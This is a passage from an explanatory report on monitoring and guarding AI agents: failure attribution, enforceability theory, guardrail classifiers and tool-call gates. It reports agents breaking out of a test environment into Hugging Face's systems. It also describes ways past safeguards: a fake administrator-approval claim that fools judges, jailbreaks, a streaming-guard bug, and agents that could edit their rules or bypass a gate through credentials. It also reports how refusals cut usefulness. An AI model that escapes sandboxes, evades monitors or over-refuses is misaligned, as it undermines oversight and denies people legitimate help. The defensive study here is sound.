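Most of these benchmarks contain fairly short runs. Half of the Who&When logs that Raj and colleagues used have fewer than 2,400 tokens (words or parts of words). In a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, researchers planted errors in runs that average 7.5 steps. DeFA found the exact step with the error in 80.3% of 300 such runs, but the same model found it in 69.7% when it read each log all at once, so DeFA's high score is mostly due to an easier test.

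Real investigations can involve far more material. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Raj and colleagues report that investigators analyzed more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents, and on each new pass found evidence they had missed before.

Language models tend to settle on a plausible cause before they have read everything. Raj and colleagues repeatedly told a judge to challenge its answer and look for evidence it hadn't yet examined. They tested this on 50 failures with a median length of 286,000 tokens and scored the judge with F1, which combines precision and recall into one figure between 0 and 1. Over four rounds, Claude Opus 4.8 improved from 0.471 to 0.608, while only asking it to reconsider brought it to 0.479. For GPT-5.5, the two instructions worked equally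 well.

On short traces, the same pressure lowered GPT-5.5's accuracy on Who&When from 52% to 44%, probably because the model had already read everything and began to abandon correct answers. Refund runs like the shop's are short, so one careful reading is likely to work better than having the model doubt its answer four times.

### When a failure has several defensible causes

All these percentages are calculated as if each failure had one correct explanation. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three experts independently reviewed 289 logs and marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure. They differed in up to about 60% of cases. In the paper's illustration, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first and another accepts a solution that starts with code, so they blame different steps. The researchers conclude that benchmarks accepting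 only one answer per failure mark many reasonable diagnoses as wrong. When they sampled a model's answer several times, the causes it named were a good match for the experts'.

The objection is partly right, since even the annotators of Who&When were unsure of many labels. But some of the disagreement among the experts in this study probably arose because they received no guidance on what a correct strategy would be and could mark as many steps as they liked. Newer methods also match the original Who&When labels about half the time, while the best of Zhang and colleagues' own methods scored 14%. That improvement would be hard to explain if the labels were mostly arbitrary.

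Which step counts as the cause of a failure can depend on the definition. Chen and colleagues' formula defines the cause as the first step after which no continuation could succeed. Taken literally, that is the €900 payment in the refund run, because until then the agent could still have searched again. Under their written rule, however, a later step counts as the cause only if it was responsible for catching the earlier mistake. No step had that responsibility, so the cause is the search. A company that wants consistent diagnoses has to choose a definition before anyone starts labeling.

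*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends naming the first upstream failure that the trace can support. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey, notes that researchers can extend the usual definition to several interacting causes. The shop could combine the two approaches by having a judge diagnose the refund run ten times and ranking the steps by how often the judge names each one. If the judge names the search six times, the refund request three times and the payment once, the engineer would test them by replay in that order.

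She may well make more than one repair. Removing version 7 from the index would correct the small refunds that a cap misses, and a cap would stop large overpayments unrelated to the index, such as a €90 refund that the agent enters as €900. Having the agent check a document's date could protect it from other outdated policies.

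## Deciding which rules can be enforced at run time

A cap on issue_refund works because the amount appears in the call before any money moves. Violations of other rules may be harder to see. Suppose the shop writes five rules for its agent:

- It makes no single refund above €200 without a person's approval.
- It refunds no customer more than €1,000 in a day.
- Every customer eventually gets an answer.
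- It never misleads a customer.
- It treats men and women equally.

Software can enforce the two refund limits exactly. It can't do so for the other three rules as written, and the reason is different for each.

### Schneider's limit on monitors that halt

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a company can enforce by watching a program run. He studied execution monitors, which observe each step of a program and halt it when the next step would break a rule. Firewalls and most access controls in operating systems are of this type. Such a monitor has no information about what the program will do later or might have done instead, which restricts the rules it can enforce in three ways:

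1. The monitor observes one run at a time, so the rule must class each run as acceptable or unacceptable without comparing it with others.
2. A run might end at any moment, so the monitor can't rely on a later step to repair a violation. It must halt a run that breaks the rule, even if the next step would have put things right.
3. The monitor has to halt a bad run at some point, so every violation must show after a finite number of steps.

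Rules that meet these conditions are called safety properties. A rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it has a finite beginning that no continuation can make acceptable. The refund run up to and including the €900 payment is such a beginning.

With a liveness property, by contrast, every finite run has some continuation that satisfies the rule. "Every customer eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property, because a customer who has waited a week could still get an answer tomorrow. There is therefore never a point at which the monitor should halt the run, and halting it would guarantee that no answer came. In a similar example from online commerce, Schneider notes that once a customer has paid, a monitor can block everything the seller does except deliver, but the seller can still do nothing.

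Adding a deadline turns the rule into a safety property. If every customer must get an answer within 60 seconds, a monitor can detect a violation at second 61. But a monitor that can only halt the agent can't enforce the deadline, because time keeps passing after the agent halts. Schneider notes that a limit counted in steps would be enforceable, since a halted program takes no more steps, but the shop's customer would still have no answer. Basin and colleagues (2012) later refined the theory by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. To meet the deadline, the shop needs a monitor that can act, for example by sending a holding reply after 50 seconds. The shop also has to decide whether a holding reply counts as an answer.

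Guardrails for agents often block a forbidden call and let the run continue. Schneider found that letting a monitor do this as well as halt the run doesn't expand the set of rules it can enforce.

### What a monitor gains by holding actions back

A monitor can enforce more rules if it can also suppress actions and insert them later. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker modeled such a monitor in *Edit automata* (2005) and called the model an edit automaton.

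Suppose the shop wants a confirmation email to follow every refund. A run breaks this rule when the agent issues the refund and satisfies it again when the agent sends the email, so the rule isn't a safety property. An edit automaton would hold the refund back, return "success" to the agent, and release both actions once the agent asked to send the email. If the agent crashed before asking, the shop wouldn't issue the refund. Databases use the same idea to make a group of changes take effect together or not at all.

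*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* extends the same researchers' model to programs that may run forever. It shows that edit automata can enforce "renewal properties", as long as software can check any finite run against the rule and a run with no actions satisfies it. Under a renewal property, an endless run is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings are. An acceptable endless run therefore keeps reaching points where its actions so far satisfy the rule, and the monitor can then release the actions it has held back. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties.

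Overlapping tasks can prevent this. One of the researchers' examples is a rule that a program must eventually close every resource it opens. If the program always opens the next resource before closing the last, its resources are never all closed at once. A busy shop has the same problem, because a customer is nearly always waiting for an answer.

The monitor also has to fake the result of every action it holds back, which it can't do when the result comes only from the outside world. As Ligatti and colleagues point out, a monitor can't pretend to send an email and then wait for the reply. A refund poses the same problem if the agent's confirmation has to include the payment provider's transaction number.

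### Sorting the five rules

| Rule | What the check needs | Can a gate enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| No refund above €200 without approval | The proposed call and any approval | Yes |
| No more than €1,000 a day per customer | A stored total for each customer and a reliable clock | Yes |
| Every customer eventually gets an answer | Nothing would suffice, since no finite run violates the rule | No, though a monitor that can reply itself can enforce a deadline |
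| Never mislead a customer | A judgment about meaning | Only as reliably as the judgment |
| Treat men and women equally | A comparison between runs | No |

The daily limit needs only a small state machine, with a separate copy for each customer and day:

```
          total + refund ≤ 1,000:
          pay, then add refund to total
                  ┌─────┐
                  │     ▼
              ┌───┴────────┐   total + refund > 1,000   ┌───────────┐
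total = 0 ──► │ WITHIN CAP │ ─────────────────────────► │ VIOLATION │
              └────────────┘   (the gate blocks this)   └───────────┘
```

Suppose a customer asks for four refunds in one day, and a person approves the two above €200:

| Refund | Total before | Decision | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|
| €600, approved | €0 | Pay | €600 |
| €300, approved | €600 | Pay | €900 |
| €150 | €900 | Block | €900 |
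| €100 | €900 | Pay | €1,000 |

The customer could start a new chat for each request, so the total has to carry over from one run to the next. For this rule, the monitor treats everything the agent does in a day as one sequence. Refunds that go out by another route won't count toward the total unless the shop adds them. The daily limit also wouldn't have stopped the original €900 refund, so the shop still needs the €200 rule.

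"Never mislead a customer" is a safety property, because a misleading email violates it as soon as the agent sends it. But misleading emails are hard to recognize. The gate can't detect them with a simple numerical comparison, so it has to rely on a person or a language model, and both will make mistakes.

Equal treatment fails Schneider's first condition. His own example of such a failure is information flow, because whether a program leaks a secret depends partly on what it would have output if the secret had been different. Whether the agent treated a woman equally likewise depends on what it would have done for a man with the same request, and that run may never have happened. To test for unequal treatment, the shop can resubmit old requests to a test copy of the agent with only the customer's name changed, or compare refusal rates for men and women over many runs. A gate could at most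 keep names and titles out of the model's input, and the agent might still infer a customer's sex from her purchases.

### How agents strain the classical theory

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, asks how much of this theory still holds for agents that call tools. He lists four ways in which agents strain its assumptions:

- A fallible judge may have to decide whether an action breaks a rule.
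- Actions such as payments may be irreversible.
- Actions carry data with no fixed range, such as amounts and customer numbers.
- Untrusted text, such as a web page or an email, can steer what the agent proposes.

No single theorem in the paper covers all four. The first result assumes that the gate always receives correct answers to the factual questions in its rules, such as whether a person approved the refund. Under that assumption, Ray proves that the gate can block every violation and leave acceptable runs untouched for exactly those safety properties that its state machine can track.

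A gate can't enforce every rule that an edit automaton can. Ray's example is the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. The gate has to decide on the payment at once. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it interferes with a run that might have followed the rule. Letting the gate replace a forbidden call with a permitted one doesn't allow it to enforce any more rules. The theorem covers human approval only if the approver never lets a violation through.

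The shop might also want to check the rules themselves, using a tool that warns it when a rule can never block anything, such as a rule against refunds that are both above €200 and below €100. Ray proves that no program can do this for every set of rules if the rule language has two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero. A program can do it, though it may be slow, if the language only lets counters increase and only lets rules compare each counter with fixed limits. The daily cap meets these restrictions because each day gets a new counter, so no counter has to be reset.

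When the judge can make mistakes, the gate has to trade missed violations against wrongly blocked actions. For a single decision, the available information sets a best possible trade-off, which no combination of judges using that information can beat. Over several steps, this trade-off isn't enough to predict what a gate will do, because blocking a call changes what the agent does next. Ray describes two systems whose logs look identical until a call is blocked. One then stops safely, while the other proposes a new violation. A team that runs its rules only in observe mode therefore won't learn how its agent reacts when they start blocking calls.

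### The risk bound

Ray also shows how to set a judge's threshold so that the share of runs with a violation stays below a chosen limit, δ. The method is called conformal risk control. The shop collects *n* examples of real violations, has the judge give each a risk score, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. If a run has *H* steps to check, the threshold is the score at position

⌊(*n* + 1) × δ / *H*⌋

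where the brackets mean rounding down. The gate blocks everything that scores at or above the threshold.

For the rule against misleading customers, *H* = 2, because the refund run sends the customer two messages, the email and the closing reply. If the shop accepts violations in at most 5% of runs, each message can have a miss rate of 2.5%. With 199 examples of misleading messages, the position is 200 × 0.025 = 5, so the gate blocks any message that scores at least as high as the fifth-lowest example. The chance of missing a new violation is at most 5 in 200. The chance of missing at least one in a run is at most 5%, the sum for the two messages, even if the judge tends to make the same mistake on both.

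With 30 examples, the position is 31 × 0.025 = 0.775, which rounds down to 0, so the gate has to block every message. That meets the 5% limit but makes the agent useless. The shop needs at least 39 examples to avoid this, and it may not have that many if violations are rare.

The bound requires the violations in the sample to be exchangeable with those the agent commits in use, which roughly means that the two groups would be statistically indistinguishable if mixed together. The bound may stop holding when the shop changes its model or its agent starts to mislead people in a new way. The 5% is an average over possible samples and runs, so a gate set using an unlucky sample could do worse.

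An attacker can break the assumption deliberately. If altered text can raise the judge's miss rate by up to η at each step, the bound grows from δ to δ + *H*η. Ray added a 16-token claim of administrator approval to descriptions of violations and kept the blocking threshold fixed. The miss rate clearly rose for eight of 11 judges, by 20 to 60 percentage points. A 20-point rise would raise the shop's bound to at least 5% + 2 × 20% = 45%. The results for the other three judges, which included Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, were inconclusive.

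### The price in usefulness

Ray tested 23 judges on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks in which attackers try to hijack an agent. The judges saw 97 ordinary requests and 35 attacker goals, without the surrounding conversation. Ray used half the violations to set the blocking threshold and the other half to test it. With so few examples, a 5% limit on missed violations forced every judge to block everything. At a 10% limit, a judge based on Google's Gemma 2 missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of acceptable requests. On a set of 60 proposed actions that included some clearer cases, another small model met the 10% limit on average and wrongly blocked only 3% of acceptable actions.

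He also ran a small agent on full tasks, with attacks hidden in the data it read. Each setup ran 949 times.

| Gate | Tool calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| Light | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| Heavy | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

The light gate's effect on attacks was not statistically significant across the groups of tasks. The heavy gate clearly reduced attacks, but it also cut the share of completed office tasks from 26.4% to 16.3%, even though no attack succeeded in those tasks without a gate.

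In a separate comparison of 389 matched pairs of runs, 34 attacks succeeded only without the heavy gate and five succeeded only with it. Blocking one call sometimes led the agent to take different steps, during which another attack succeeded. These experiments used fixed thresholds rather than ones set by conformal risk control, so they show the downsides heavy blocking can have but don't test the bound. The agent and the gates' judges were small models, and stronger ones might make the trade-off less severe.

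### What "certified" does not cover

Ray calls a gate "certified" if it enforces a rule exactly, given correct answers to the factual questions, or if its average risk stays within a bound under the statistical assumptions. Certification in either sense does not mean that the agent's behavior is safe in general.

A certificate also can't show that the shop chose the right rule. A gate that enforced version 7 perfectly would still allow the €900 refund. The certificate also doesn't guarantee that the facts the gate receives are correct. If one person holds two customer accounts, the daily limit allows her €2,000.

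Exact rules do have one advantage under attack. A false claim of approval in an email can mislead a judge, but it has no effect on the daily cap, which depends only on the customer, the date and the amounts. The shop therefore benefits from turning whatever parts of a vague rule it can into exact checks. It can't define every misleading statement, but it can block any email that confirms a refund different from the one it paid. The email in the refund run would have passed this check, because the shop had paid €900.

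## Filtering inputs and outputs with classifiers

After the shop has turned what it can into exact checks, a rule such as "never mislead a customer" still requires someone to judge what a message means. A text guardrail automates that judgment for the messages that enter a model and the replies that leave it. It has five parts:

1. A policy states in words what the text may not contain, such as pressure on a customer to drop a valid claim.
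2. A detector reads the text and returns a score, often between 0 and 1.
3. A threshold turns the score into a decision. The shop might act on any score of 0.8 or more.
4. An action follows. The software can block the message, redact part of it, have a model rewrite it, or escalate it to a person or a stronger detector.
5. A fallback determines what happens if the detector breaks or takes too long.

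The usual historical reference points are NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails and Meta's Llama Guard, both from 2023. NeMo Guardrails lets developers program rules around a model. Llama Guard is a language model fine-tuned to label prompts and replies as safe or unsafe. *SentGuard* (2026) presents a newer guard and still includes the third and fourth versions of Llama Guard in its comparisons.

### Four kinds of detector

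| Detector | How it works | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | Search for fixed words or formats | Almost free, and predictable | Ignore meaning |
| Small fine-tuned classifier | Learns the policy from labeled examples | Fast and cheap | Needs new training when the policy changes |
| General model with a written policy | Reads the policy and the text, then gives a verdict | The operator can change the policy by editing it | Adds the cost and delay of another model call |
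| Activation probe | Scores the numbers that the main model computes as it works | Almost no extra computation | Needs access to the model's internals |

Pattern rules are as unreliable for filtering free text as they are for redacting it. For example, a rule against the word "kill" would block a customer who asks whether a spray kills weeds.

Small classifiers can be as accurate as much larger general models. In *SentGuard*'s tests on five benchmarks, Qwen3Guard, an open 8-billion-parameter model trained for this task, had an average F1 of 88.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 86.1% and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 78.7%. But these benchmarks cover common kinds of harm and probably don't include pressuring customers to drop a claim. To catch that, the shop would have to train its own classifier or write the rule into a general model's instructions.

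Some guard models generate reasoning before giving a verdict, which makes them slower. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained guards on the same data with and without this step and found that it did not improve accuracy. A label-only classifier with 395 million parameters reached an average F1 of 82.9% with about a hundredth of the computation. Na concedes that current benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to help.

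A probe uses even less computation. As a language model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* the weights, *b* a constant, and σ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on every layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Processing the same token with a separate 4-billion-parameter model takes about 8 billion operations, or about 20,000 times as many. Normally, only the provider of a rented model could add such a probe.

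Google has deployed probes on Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) compares these probes with Gemini models prompted to do the same task.

| Detector | False alarms, ordinary coding requests | False alarms, harmless security questions | Missed attacks, short inputs | Missed attacks, very long inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
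| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 16.0% | 13.4% |
| Simple linear probe | 1.1% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Google's selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% |

The simple probe averages its scores over the whole input, so one harmful passage in a very long text has little effect on the result. The selected probe scores windows of ten tokens and uses the highest score. It performed about as well as the prompted models with less than a ten-thousandth of the compute. No detector was best on every kind of input, and all had trouble with harmless questions about security.

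### Why most alarms can be false

Violations are rare in most traffic, so even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests a day and 0.1% of them, or 1,000, violate the policy. With a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%, the detector gives:

- True alarms: 1,000 × 95% = 950
- False alarms: 999,000 × 1% = 9,990
- Precision: 950 / (950 + 9,990) = 8.7%

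About eleven alarms in twelve are false. The operator can raise the threshold, but the detector then misses more violations. With invented figures for three thresholds, the choice might look like this:

| Threshold | Violations caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 990 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| 0.8 | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 0.95 | 700 | 999 | 41% |

A benchmark can hide this problem because it usually contains a much larger share of violations than live traffic does. If half the test cases were violations, the detector at 0.8 would have a precision of 99% and an F1 of 97%, compared with an F1 of 16% on the live service.

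In a cascade, a second detector checks whatever the first one flags. If it keeps 95% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones, about 903 true and 500 false alarms remain, so precision rises to about 64% and recall falls to about 90%. The second detector handles only 10,940 requests, or 1.1% of the traffic, so the operator can use a slower and more expensive model there.

These figures assume the second detector achieves those rates on requests the first one flagged. If the 5% comes from a test on ordinary traffic, the calculation is valid only when the two detectors make errors independently. They often won't, because a harmless request that the first detector flags probably resembles a violation, and the second may flag it for the same reason. If the second detector kept 30% of the false alarms, about 3,000 would remain and precision would be 23%. The operator should therefore measure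 the second detector's error rates on requests the first one flagged.

In Google's version, the probe decides alone when its score is very low or very high, and Gemini 2.5 Flash handles the uncertain cases. Kramár and colleagues report that this combination made fewer errors than using Flash for everything, at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error overlap. Their error measure weights false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks because attacks are rare.

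### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first version. Its policy, or "constitution", lists forbidden subjects, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and permitted ones, such as high-school chemistry. A language model writes sample requests and replies for each subject. The researchers translate and reword these to add variety, then train one classifier on inputs and another on outputs.

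The researchers' prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which was too much for practical use. For the next version, they expanded the list of permitted subjects, used a smaller model, and chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks within set limits on false alarms. Under one limit, the refusal rate could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on a public collection of longer conversations.

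This version increased computation by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the same work, the rise was not statistically significant. The classifiers cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%. These results cover only chemical weapons. With the prototype's broader constitution, the improved method had a false positive rate of about 1.74%. In a later public trial, one participant found a universal jailbreak, a single method that drew detailed answers to all eight test questions.

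The 2026 version made three changes. First, an "exchange classifier" replaced the separate input and output classifiers. It reads each reply together with the request, because a reply that looks harmless alone may be harmful as an answer to a particular question. This made the system more robust but required 50% more compute. Second, the system became a cascade, in which a model a third the size of the main classifier screens every exchange and passes about 10% to the main classifier. Third, a linear probe replaced the smaller model.

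| System | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Live requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The first stage of the two-model cascade accounted for about 77% of the cascade's computation because it ran on all traffic, even though each check used little. Replacing it with a probe that needs almost no computation removed most of that load. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1% to the computation for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0.

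On live traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal. For each escalated exchange, the system averages the two scores, giving the probe's a weight of 55% and the second classifier's 45%. Cunningham and colleagues found that these scores were less correlated than those of two ordinary classifiers, which helps explain why combining them worked better than using either alone.

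The improvement in refusals is less certain than the saving in cost. Anthropic describes the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop, but the first figure comes from the small 2025 sample. In the 2026 paper's comparison, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, and both intermediate systems refused fewer requests than the final one. The paper doesn't report how many of the refused requests were real violations, so readers can't calculate the classifiers' precision from it.

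The evidence on robustness rests on few discovered vulnerabilities. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts on the final system and found one serious vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. At the previous generation's rate, that many attempts would have produced 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time.

Srikumar and Nguyen cite the fall in computing cost as an example for other companies and urge them to match monitoring to risk. For instance, an agent that checks loan applications needs closer monitoring than one that summarizes meetings.

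### What happens after a block

A false alarm does less harm when the response to a flagged request is mild. Anthropic reroutes many flagged requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them, according to its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*. If someone asks Claude Opus 5.5 about certain areas of virology, for example, Opus 5 answers and the user sees a notice. The classifiers also check files, search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can trigger the switch. Anthropic blocks attempts to extract a model's internal reasoning rather than rerouting them.

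Companies that connect to Claude through its API have to set up this switch themselves. Until they do, a blocked request returns status code 200, which normally means success, along with a reason for stopping. If the shop counted only error codes, its dashboard would show these blocks as normal replies.

In June 2026, some of Anthropic's safeguards acted on requests about developing advanced language models without telling the user. Willison quotes the company's explanation that hidden safeguards could be narrower and quicker to release, and its admission that hiding them was "the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic then made them visible.

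Overall refusal rates can hide how heavily refusals affect particular users. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 that month with almost all biology requests blocked. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that when testers counted refusals as failures, the model's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56%. A biology student would have found the model far less useful than the average user would.

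In August, Anthropic rewrote the constitution for biology and retrained the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), this cut the number of rerouted biology requests by about 85%. The company says the new classifier still generally detects harmful requests, but it gives no miss rate, so outsiders can't tell how much the change weakened protection. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that some users could also see roughly 60% fewer interventions on cybersecurity.

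### Checking a reply as it streams

Chat applications usually show a reply while the model is still writing it. If the shop checks only complete replies and its model writes 50 tokens a second, a customer waits ten seconds to see any of a 500-token reply. A streaming guard checks the text as it appears and stops the reply when the score crosses the threshold. The version in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) first checks the user's prompt, then labels each new token safe, unsafe or controversial.

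To keep up, the guard has to make each decision faster than the model writes a token. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) expresses this as a ratio:

ρ = guard's time per decision / model's time per token

If the model takes 20 milliseconds per token and the guard takes 5, ρ is 0.25. The guard then decides before the next token is due, and the application can withhold it. If the guard takes 60 milliseconds, ρ is 3, and about three more tokens appear before the first decision. It also falls further behind with every token unless it checks less often. *SentGuard* checks whole sentences. *PGuard* (2026) reads the main model's activations and can score a sample of tokens instead of all of them, because harmful content usually extends over a phrase or passage.

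Frequent checks raise the chance of a false alarm. If each of 500 tokens had an independent 0.01% chance of wrongly stopping a reply, about 5% of harmless replies would stop early (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰). Scores for neighboring tokens are correlated, so the real figure would differ, but one odd word could still stop a harmless reply. Cunningham and colleagues reduce this risk by averaging the probe's scores over 16 tokens in training and using a running average in use.

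The software that stops the stream also needs testing. During the trial of Anthropic's first prototype, a programming error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply. Sharma and colleagues received what at first looked like a universal jailbreak and traced it to this error.

Even without such an error, a streaming guard can't retract what the user has already read. The shop could stream its agent's chat replies, where a delay is annoying, but hold each email until the guard has checked the whole message.

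### When the check itself fails

If the detector crashes or doesn't return a result in time, a fail-closed guardrail blocks the waiting request, while a fail-open one lets it through unchecked.

Suppose the detector is unavailable for a random 0.1% of the million daily requests. Failing closed turns away 1,000 requests, of which 999 are acceptable. Failing open lets through about one more violation, on top of the 50 a day that the working detector misses. Failing open is probably better for mild violations such as rude messages, but failing closed makes more sense when a single violation could be very serious. The shop could also retry the check or pass the conversation to a person, if one is available.

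A guardrail can also be off without anyone noticing. Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers didn't run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026). About 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges there. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so no reviewer received an alert.

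Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent in that period, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest were deliberate safety tests. Anthropic could do this review only because it still had the raw transcripts.

A missing guardrail produces no alarms, so the dashboard looks the same as on a day without violations. To notice the difference, the shop should record every check, including those that find nothing, and compare the number of checks with the number of requests. It can also regularly send a harmless test message that the guardrail should block. UiPath's *Monitoring guardrails*, a guide to its agent software, describes traces that record what a guardrail detected, how severe it was, where it occurred and what action followed. This helps explain an alarm but doesn't replace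 the count of checks.

### Shadow mode

Before letting a guardrail block anything, a company can run it on live traffic in shadow mode, which only records what the guardrail would have blocked. Observe mode does the same for tool calls. Anthropic got the 0.05% figure by running its new system in shadow mode on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026.

If the shop ran its detector for two weeks on 1,000 replies a day, the detector would score 14,000 replies. At the error rates above, it would raise about 140 false alarms and 13 true ones. A reviewer could read all 153 flagged replies in about 13 hours at five minutes each, and the shop could then adjust the policy or threshold before the detector blocked any replies to customers. Thirteen violations are too few to measure recall precisely, and the shop would need to audit unflagged replies to estimate how many violations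 the detector missed.

Violations still reach customers during those two weeks, so a shadow trial is a poor choice for a rule whose violation would do serious harm. It also can't show how customers react to being blocked. Some will reword a valid request and try again, and others will give up without complaining. The shop could find out by first turning on blocking for a small share of customers.

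### The limit of judging by wording

A text filter assesses what a message contains, but the harm may depend on facts outside the message. The email in the refund run was accurate, and it would have been proper if a manager had approved the payment. A filter that reads only the email gets the same text either way, so it has no basis for scoring the two cases differently.

Dangerous knowledge is also hard to filter because it can have legitimate uses. Anthropic points out that scientists must grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, so a request for help may look the same whether the purpose is medical or hostile. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders often ask about the same weaknesses, which helps explain why Google's detectors flagged harmless security questions much more often than ordinary requests.

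More training can make a classifier better at interpreting text, but it can't supply facts that the text doesn't contain. Anthropic therefore also considers how much it trusts an account, and gives verified security and biology organizations less restricted access. For the €900 refund, the missing facts are the current limit and whether anyone approved the payment, and a check needs both before issue_refund runs.

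## Checking an agent's actions before they execute

A gate can look up the two facts that a text filter lacks in the refund run. It sits between the agent and its tools and treats every call the model proposes as a request that it may refuse. A check usually takes five steps:

1. The application intercepts the proposed call before it reaches the tool.
2. The gate confirms that the tool exists and that the arguments have the right format.
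3. It gathers the facts its rules need, such as whom the agent is acting for, what the agent has already done and what the shop's records contain.
4. A policy engine applies the rules to the call and these facts.
5. The application carries out the decision, and the gate adds it to the log.

Security engineers call the policy engine the "policy decision point" and the code that holds back the call the "policy enforcement point". Keeping them separate lets several agents share one set of rules, but each agent still needs enforcement code in front of its own tools.

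The engine can allow the call, deny it with a reason, rewrite it or send it to a person. Rewriting is the least developed of these options. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate with companion software that looks for a small change that would make a denied call acceptable. In a test on recorded denials, the software found such a change for 88 of the 252 calls that had failed because of an argument's value, in a median of 2 milliseconds. Most of these changes sent a refund back to the original payment method. The gate doesn't yet use this software on live calls. A permitted call also isn't always the right one. Cutting the €900 refund to €200 would satisfy version 9, but nobody would have decided that the customer should get €200.

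### Why the gate must hold the credentials

Computer security has long called such a component a reference monitor. It must check every access, be impossible for attackers to alter, and be small enough for people to verify. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) points out that newer defenses for agents restate principles of this kind, including least privilege, which gives each component only the access it needs.

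The first requirement is not met if the agent can reach a tool by another route. An agent that can run code and read the payment provider's password could send the €900 without calling issue_refund. The gate should therefore be the only program that holds the password, like He and Yu's control program.

An agent that can edit files might also edit the rules or switch the gate off, so the gate should run under an account that the agent can't change. The gate in *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) lacks this separation. It runs within the agent's own software, and the paper's security claims don't cover attackers who already control that software.

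The third requirement is easier to meet with short, explicit rules than with a language model, whose billions of weights nobody can inspect by reading them. Sankar's group covered 43 tools in three areas of customer service with 583 lines of rules, which a person can read in full.

### The €200 rule as a policy

The shop could write its rule as follows, in an invented notation modeled on the three kinds of rule that Sankar and colleagues use:

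```
permit   issue_refund  when  order.customer == session.customer
require  refund.amount <= current_policy.limit
         or an unused approval exists for this order and amount
forbid   issue_refund  when  order.under_fraud_review
```

The gate allows a call only if at least one permit applies, every requirement is met, no forbid applies and no rule produces an error. For the refund run, it would gather these facts:

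| Fact | Where the gate gets it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | The proposed call | €900 |
| Customer | The login session | The person in the chat |
| Owner of the order | The order database | The same person |
| Limit | The shop's register of current policies | €200, from version 9 |
| Approval | The approval system | None |
| Fraud review | The order database | No |

The permit rule applies and the forbid rule doesn't, but the call fails the requirement because €900 is more than €200 and nobody has approved it. The gate holds the call and sends it to a person for approval.

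Only the amount comes from the model. If the gate took the limit from the agent's search result, it would use the €1,000 from version 7 and allow the payment. If issue_refund had an argument called "approved", the model could fill in "true". If the gate accepted a name typed into the chat as proof of identity, anyone could claim a refund on someone else's order.

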